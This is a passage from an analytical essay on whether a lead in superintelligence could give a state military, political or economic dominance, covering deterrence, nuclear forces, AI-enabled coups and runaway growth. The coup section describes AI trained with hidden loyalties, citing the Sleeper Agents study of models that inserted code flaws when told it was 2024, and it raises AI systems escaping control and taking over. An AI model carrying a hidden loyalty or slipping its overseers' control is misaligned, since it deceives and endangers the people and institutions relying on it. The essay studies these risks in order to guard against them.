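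In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but with numbers like these a person can find each step more likely than not and still expect the whole scheme to fail.

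### Seeing the bid in time

Progress towards superintelligence may include no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic, for example, credited AI with 1 per cent of its research and development in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A rival that had decided to act at full automation would have to judge whether 80 or 95 per cent was close enough, using figures that Anthropic might stop publishing.

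*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that full automation is about the last point at which a rival could usefully react. An earlier trigger would be hard to define, because the programming ability that makes a model useful to customers also makes it useful for AI research. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. They can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less.

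Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the American power grid.

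The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With an internal AI project, the rival may not know that anything has happened.

Under the proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals open their AI projects to inspection, so that they no longer had to depend on spies alone. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect them. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until its rival admitted inspectors, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail. MIRI prefers to set limits earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both, but strict limits on them would also delay useful AI.

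### Whether the threat is credible

A state that attacks an AI project also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they thought they could soon catch up. If American leaders expected that, they would not take China's threat of an attack seriously.

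China, for its part, could not rely on American promises. Delaney argues that hardly anything the United States said before it gained a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards, because other countries could no longer enforce its promises. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but it might not want to restrict itself this way. A government that expected to lose its independence might therefore take risks that would otherwise look absurd.

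Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether this could lead to preventive war, which states have sometimes started for fear that a rival was about to become much stronger. They give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if its rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

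Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran could not respond with a nuclear strike, as China or the United States could. States have often held back even from attacking countries without nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. The record suggests that covert sabotage is a much more believable threat than missile strikes.

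If war is less likely while rivals don't believe in superintelligence, convincing evidence of a lead raises the risk. Concealing the lead could therefore keep the peace for a while. But a rival that discovered it late would have less time to negotiate, and might think an immediate attack was its last chance.

### What sabotage could achieve

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after an attack they can usually go back to the last good one. Damage to hardware takes longer to repair but is harder to inflict. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and are spread over many sites run by different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could cut power to the remaining chips. In tabletop exercises about AI races, players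 representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

Rivals could also attempt more severe sabotage. Delaney suggests that China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the American military afraid to rely on it. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years, but it would make a wider nuclear war much more likely.

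Hendrycks and Khoja report a further objection to using sabotage as a deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on would force the state to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It would also reveal the state's intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

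A threat too weak to deter a race could still prevent a decisive advantage. A follower six months behind could erase the lead by setting the leader back six months, provided it did not suffer a similar delay itself. The gaps measured between American and Chinese models in 2026 were small enough that even a modest delay would have mattered. During an intelligence explosion, however, the follower would have to act early, before the difference in capability grew too large. A country with no competitive AI programme, such as Russia, would gain only time from delaying the leader.

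### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, the project threatens the survival of rival states, which would have good reason to attack it or steal its results. A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

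A country racing to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no reason to try to beat them. The second is that it keeps its progress secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work. The third is that its rivals still expect to win, but this would require a race so close that nobody could pause for safety without risking falling behind.

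They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their numerical illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, so a state needs only about 11 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, and inspections would not have to be close to perfect.

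That result depends on the low payoff for winning alone, which is set at only 2 because of the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny. If a government values winning alone at 9, it must be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. From 10 upwards, no amount of trust is enough to make it hold back. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a state could win safely. People who think it could will see a race worth winning, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

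Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear that a rival will build superintelligence is enough to make a state build its own. Suppose the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, but sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one. It would hold back if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

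Whether China is racing is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and they see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

### Between copying and false alarms

A leader that is open about its progress helps rivals copy it and shows them when to strike, but secrecy is not clearly safer. Katzke and Futerman write that rivals can keep pace with an American project if their espionage works, and may turn to force if it fails. The strictest security would probably also concentrate the project in a few isolated places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

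Better protection can also change how rivals attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of computer security for AI projects, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without missiles. But the same weaknesses would let rivals steal the weights, and criminals or terrorists might get in as well.

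Secrecy also means fewer people might notice a mistake or an abuse of power. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Chan and colleagues write that people with secret access to the best AI could use it against existing institutions, for example by persuading important decision-makers.

Rivals that cannot see what the leader has may also overestimate it. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI capability as they count missiles or aircraft, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because it believed Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. A government that reads about secret American models "far more powerful" than the public ones is in a similar position, since it cannot test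 them and has reason to assume the worst.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could provoke an early or mistaken attack, but attribute this danger to the race itself and think agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. That is plausible if the inspections happen, but without them, a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects gives states more occasions to act on a false alarm.

Inspectors would need to learn whether a rival was making a bid for dominance without learning how its AI worked. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research on arms control, which found that many agreements fail because monitoring reveals either too little to build trust or too much for a state's security. For AI, inspectors might check how many chips a project was using and whether it had automated its research, without seeing the weights or the training methods.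 Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training sites apart from the data centres that run military AI, so that an inspection of one reveals nothing about the other. Both sides would have to agree to this before either had a decisive lead, because a state that already had one would have little reason to let inspectors in.

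## Using a lead to gain military or political control

A project that kept inspectors out and stayed ahead would still have to turn better AI into power over people, and its lead would be decisive only if it lasted long enough to do that. To defeat another country, the project would need weapons and forces able to use them, while taking over its own country would require the obedience of the people or machines that already hold the weapons.

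### The case for a decisive military advantage

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 troops killed and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 killed and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, stealth and sensors, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

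The lead a project needs depends on the pace of progress, as in Kokotajlo's argument. A six-month lead, roughly what the United States had over China in 2026, would be worth 20 years of normal progress if progress ran forty times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, but his reason is that the first superintelligent systems might be able to hack and shut down older militaries before anyone had built new weapons.

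The Gulf War is a poor guide to how long it would take to turn a lead in AI into military control. The coalition's stealth aircraft and guided bombs were already in service when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Even so, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces and over five weeks bombing before the ground attack began. A project with a new AI system would first have to design, build and learn to use its weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped without overthrowing its government.

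### From better AI to stronger armies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and deliver their full benefits only when people redesign other things around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor.

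Armed forces also took decades to absorb electricity. The main inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but military uses such as radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the aiming of naval guns were still spreading between the world wars. If the thirty years from the steam turbine generator of 1884 to the First World War were cut to a tenth, that would still be three years, six times as long as a six-month lead. The whole process may not speed up that much, since armed forces have to retrain people and rewrite plans as well as invent things.

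A military advantage from AI could be slow to arrive and still last. Ding and Dafoe reject the common view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and even out military power. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too small for it to exploit electricity as Britain did. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It kept pace much better in submarines, a narrower technology.

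The country with the best AI may therefore need the best factories too. Aschenbrenner notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country with excellent models but a weak industrial base might do worse than a rival with slightly older models and more factories.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even if an AI system had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, someone would still have to set up the factories and production processes. The armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, and the people involved want different things and know things they don't share. In the same collection, Karl Mueller assumes that militaries would need more than a few years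 after human-level AI arrives to integrate it widely.

These delays would be shorter if robots did the building and the fighting, as Aschenbrenner expects. Hacking could avoid most of them, because it needs little new hardware. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could remove every intruder from its own networks and also disable its rival's communications and sensors. He does not know whether this is realistic.

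### Why nuclear weapons change the problem

A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities even while its own army is losing, whereas an attacker in a conventional war usually has to defeat the other side's army before it can do the most harm to the population. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, because a government fighting for its survival will accept a high risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

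Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who have both worked on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how AI might undermine this capability. It might help an attacker destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop the remaining missiles.

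Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably help with all of these. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As evidence that good defences already work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported stopping 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. That rate is a great success against conventional warheads, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

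### Why 95 per cent is not enough

The same difficulty applies to a first strike. Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, and an attack destroys 95 per cent of them. That leaves thirty, not far below the roughly fifty that most estimates give for North Korea. The United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its warheads. If missile defences then stopped 90 per cent of the thirty, three would still get through.

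An attacker that wanted to be safe would have to destroy every target. If there are n targets and it destroys each independently with probability p, the chance that it destroys them all is pⁿ.

| Separate targets | Chance that none survives if p is 95% | If p is 99% | If p is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | practically zero | 5% | 74% |

The table assumes that each target's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one problem for the attacker, such as a decoy that fools every sensor, could save many weapons at once. The targets also differ in importance. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

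A strike that was 95 per cent effective would greatly reduce the damage from a war that had already started, and the attacker might take more risks in a crisis as a result. But the attacker still could not dictate terms, because the victim could inflict more damage than almost any political aim is worth.

### A strike nobody can rehearse

An attacker could test its missiles on a range and its software in a simulation, but it could not test the whole attack on the real target. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, a complex system that operators run every day and improve as they learn from failures. A disarming strike would happen only once, and thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work as planned against an enemy trying to mislead them. An AI system could calculate a probability of success, but nobody could check that number against experience.

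Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that claim, the president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. A more capable system might earn more trust through its record on other problems, but it would have no record of locating a country's entire nuclear arsenal.

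The rival would be uncertain too. If it feared that the leader could disarm it, it might give way in a dispute even if a disarming attack would have failed. It might also prepare to fire sooner. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quicker to fire. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground.

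### Countermeasures and the time they take

Fearon mainly argues that a state can protect its nuclear forces without matching the leader's AI. It can isolate its command networks from the internet, build decoys, move its launchers more often or choose their routes at random, so that no AI could predict them without observing the choice. If missile defences improved, the state could turn to other means of delivery. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. An attack on command networks might also have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would quickly have to attack physically or overthrow the government.

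Many of these measures are cheap, but all take time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new abilities faster than other states can adapt. If it does, there may be what he calls windows of vulnerability. He cites a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack. An attack would have required finding every submarine, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

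A rival would notice millions of new sensors in the oceans or a huge missile shield, but it might not notice that the leader had become much better at interpreting satellite images and intercepted signals it was already collecting. Mobile launchers on land therefore look more exposed to a sudden advance than submarines do. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. If all the relevant research and construction ran ten times as fast, those twenty years would shrink to two, still longer than any lead measured between the United States and China since 2023.

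Fearon may be too confident that superintelligence would face familiar limits. He argues that if we assume it could do anything physics allows, we can't usefully discuss policy. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. The disagreement is partly about the size of the lead. Fearon's countermeasures look strong against a rival a few months ahead at today's pace, but much less certain against one that has made decades' worth of progress in a year.

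According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AI threatens deterrence, it endangers international security no matter who wins.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and the holder of a lead could defeat some of them much sooner than it could defeat a nuclear power. Azerbaijan used drones effectively in its war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects early users of military AI to be able to seize or defend territory in similar ways. But a country that could defeat every state except the nuclear powers would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it could not dominate the world.

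### Taking over a state from within

Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would be safe from coups and popular revolts. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state, including a democracy. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to do so.

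Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. Legislators voted the decree down within hours, which the Constitutional Court later credited partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively.

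Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that if a president orders something of doubtful legality, such as mass surveillance, officials can delay, ask for legal advice or refuse. Developers could build AI systems for "complete obedience". If such systems replaced these officials, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent to carry out an order, and there would be fewer people to warn the public.

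Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, and each gives a different person the opportunity.

**AI that is loyal to individuals.** A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that one person. This would require AI and robots that can do most of the work of an army or police force, and no major army is close to having them. The leader would not need to hide the replacements, because a government could defend each one as cheaper or safer. There might be no obvious point at which the remaining human staff lost the ability to stop the process.

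**Hidden loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could train systems to serve them secretly. The systems would behave normally in tests, and armed forces would then adopt them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a simple version of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told it was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A loyalty that had to survive years of varied use would be harder to hide, but AI systems that help train their successors might pass it on.

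A few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons development. Davidson told Gultasli that automated research might compress ten years of AI progress into one. Companies might keep the resulting systems for their own research, or governments might restrict them as too dangerous. Either way, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people would control them. The debate at OpenAI and Anthropic about using frontier models only internally shows how this could happen without anyone intending a coup.

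### Safeguards against a takeover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, so that a model would refuse to help with a coup no matter who asked. That would replace some of the resistance that human staff now provide. But someone who controls a model's training can remove its rules, so the three also want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. These experts would need access to the training process, because tests of a finished model might miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances.

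They also propose that projects share their most capable systems with several parties. A legislature or court with AI as good as the government's would be more likely to notice and resist a takeover. Sharing partly conflicts with strict security, since each new user adds a risk of leaks, but a project could give these institutions access without releasing the weights or selling the model to the public.

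The recommendations for governments are to set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not give anyone control of the whole army. This protection would be weaker if the suppliers all built on the same model, or if one was so much better than the others that the army came to depend on it.

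Armed forces may resist AI systems that can refuse illegal orders, because they want equipment that works when a commander gives an order. Such a system has to judge what is illegal, sometimes within seconds, and an enemy might try to trick it into refusing legal orders. But soldiers' refusal to obey illegal orders has stopped coups in the past, and AI that obeys every order would remove that safeguard. Governments would have to decide whether AI systems must have this safeguard before using them to replace staff, because afterwards the decision might belong to the person the safeguard was meant to restrain.

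### Whether a takeover needs a shorter lead

A takeover from within probably requires a much shorter lead over foreign rivals than a conquest does, and may require none. A president who filled the army with obedient machines could seize power even if another country had better AI. The lead that matters is over the courts, legislators, officials and citizens who might stop the takeover.

The conspirators would also have less to build, because a state already has weapons, bases and the authority to give orders. If the state had spent ten years automating its armed forces for ordinary reasons, the takeover itself might take days. Someone who secretly controlled those systems would only need to keep that control until the right moment. But in a conquest, the holder of the lead has to finish much of the building while it is still ahead.

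Exclusive access does depend on a lead, and here a few months might matter more than between states. Davidson points out that democracies act through hearings, consultations and elections, which take time. If AI progress ran ten times as fast as today, a six-month court case would span five years of progress at the current pace. But software alone can't arrest anyone, so as long as people make up most of the army and police, the conspirators would have to persuade, deceive or blackmail a large number of them. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly convince a huge majority of people of whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead.

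Seizing one country would also fall short of dominating the world. A group that took over the leading AI state would inherit its lead but still face other countries' nuclear weapons.

### Is a decisive advantage as likely as advocates of racing think?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the winner of a race might never gain a decisive advantage over rival states. They say their reasons are not conclusive.

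A decisive advantage probably requires a large gap. AI that is one step ahead may be unable to defeat AI one step behind. The leader might have to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. Recent experience fits this. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on several tests within weeks, and nobody gained power over a rival in between. In a fast intelligence explosion, however, even a six-month lead could contain fifteen such steps. A small step may also have a large effect near a threshold. In the table of nuclear targets, increasing the chance of success against each of 100 targets from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of total success from about a third to nine tenths.

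Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a large gap is hard to open, because catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier. The fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models supports this at the present pace of progress, but it is weak evidence about a period in which AI did most of the research. They expect diminishing returns from more hardware and data, but accept that self-improving algorithms might avoid them.

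If a gap did open, rivals could try to close it by theft or sabotage. This could well work while security is weak and progress is slow enough for a stolen model to stay useful. But AI may help defenders more than attackers, though nobody knows yet, and rivals would have to realise in time that they were falling behind.

Their last reason is that the leader might lose control of its AI, which the 2026 reports from inside OpenAI and Anthropic make more plausible. But the AI itself could then take over and dominate. The risk of losing control lowers the chance that a government will benefit from winning the race, which is what matters in deciding whether to race. It does not necessarily lower the chance that some agent will gain a decisive advantage.

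Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their conclusions in a payoff table. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than it seems. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, with these payoffs a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

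Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state which holds back makes its rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival would hold back if the state raced. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more only if it raises that chance above about 47 per cent. This is possible, especially with inspections, but the condition is much harder to meet than doubt about the prize.

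All these obstacles apply to a state that wants to dominate other states. They do much less to prevent a takeover from within, because a foreign government that stole the model would not be helping the country's own courts or legislature resist it.

| Route | What the holder must build or win over | Published estimates of time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating conventional forces | New weapons, factories and retrained forces | Aschenbrenner: a lead of one to three years. Mueller: more than a few years to integrate AI. Ding and Dafoe: many decades for electricity | Production and military reorganisation |
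| Destroying a rival's nuclear forces | Sensors and weapons able to hit every target at once | Aschenbrenner: a lead of a couple of years, possibly months. Stefanick: submarines reliable for at least 20 years | Surviving weapons, and no way to rehearse |
| Disabling nuclear command | Access to isolated networks, and forces ready to follow up | Aschenbrenner: possibly a lead of months, through hacking | The effect may be temporary |
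| Stopping retaliation with missile defences | Enormous numbers of sensors and interceptors | Aschenbrenner: a lead of a couple of years | Decoys and other means of delivery |
| Takeover with openly loyal AI | AI and robots that replace soldiers, police and officials | No firm estimate; depends on how fast the state automates | Human staff, courts and legislators, while they can still refuse |
| Takeover through hidden loyalties | Secret control of training, and adoption by the armed forces | No firm estimate; depends on when armed forces rely on the systems | Independent checks and several suppliers |
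| Takeover through exclusive access | Far better AI than other institutions have, and enough human or robot supporters | Davidson: perhaps ten years of AI progress in one; no estimate for the takeover itself | Shared access, and people who still control the weapons |

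## Using a lead to outgrow the rest of the world economically

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in August 2025, argued that the country with the best AI might be able to dominate the world without attacking another country or breaking any international norm. Its economy might grow until it produced almost everything the world makes. He called the argument speculative and set aside whether other countries would use force to stop that growth.

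### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one adds more output, but the ratio between their economies stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would remain so if both grew at 5 per cent a year.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. Today a rich country can buy more machines but not more people. With advanced AI, it could spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work, then reinvest what they produce. This loop alone makes growth fast but steady, because doubling the number of machines and robots roughly doubles output. Growth accelerates if a larger economy also does more research and so improves its technology faster.

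Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is initial output and t is time in years. The growth rate at any moment is the constant k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and don't trade with or copy from each other. If k is 0.001, kY₀ is 0.06 for the larger bloc and 0.04 for the smaller, so they start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

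| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc follows the same growth path as the larger one, always eight years and four months behind. Most of the change in their shares comes at the end, when the larger bloc is growing by more than 50% a year.

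The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson's argument requires only that growth become very fast for a while. A leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both economies eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

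### Trade and foreign suppliers

But countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stood alone while everyone else traded as one bloc, then under the same equation and value of k, its share would fall below 5 per cent within twelve years.

Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have over 70 per cent, and the same increase would give China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half, and by 1900 the United States had already overtaken it.

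A coalition could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output. Losing almost any member would leave the coalition without a majority.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some essential goods. No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself, and one that cut itself off would have to rediscover what its suppliers know. Davidson answers that cutting off trade would hurt the other countries too. If a sudden break reduced every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get terms of trade that preserved its lead.

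The losses might not be equal, though. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and everyone else's only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. Davidson also argues that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small loss once economies were doubling every year or even every week. But much of the leader's loss would probably come early, before growth was that fast.

### Diffusion and the fear of setting a precedent

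Davidson takes the diffusion of technology most seriously. Countries such as Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that others had developed.

In the example of the two blocs, suppose the smaller bloc copies enough to get a third of the boost to growth that the larger bloc gets from its own size. Its growth rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the same as the larger bloc's, and the split stays at 60 to 40. If it gets more than a third it catches up, and if it gets less it falls further behind. Once the blocs stood at 600 and 100, the smaller one would need five sixths to keep pace. Leaks therefore reduce the leader's advantage most when they happen early, which is when the leader is least likely to have tight controls.

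Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would forbid enough profitable sales to stop the technology from spreading, especially sales to other democracies. A small group that had seized power might forbid them, and could use obedient AI to enforce the ban. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

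The last objection is that people might refuse to join such a coalition for fear that some of its members would later outgrow them too. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

He suggests that members might accept the risk, as plotters in a coup do, or use AI to make binding promises to one another. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. But the United States would have to double its share of world output before it could act without a coalition, and the coalition that already has a majority of world output has no common government.

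Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would work.

### How quickly factories could build more factories

Growth on this scale needs power stations, mines and machine tools as well as software. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast such things could multiply. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity that go into machinery. It assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if technology did not otherwise improve.

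If the economy reinvested everything it made, it would double every nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories ran. These figures allow for construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. If people consumed part of the output, as standard economic models predict, the doubling time would be about 1.2 to 2.2 years. Robots and computers are a minor cost, and the main limit is how fast heavy industry can expand.

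No existing economy could grow that fast at first, because none has the right mix of industries. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output but would be about 17 per cent of the fastest-growing economy. Binder considers energy production the best single measure of the economy's physical size. In the second part of the series, he calculates that it would take roughly four years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again.

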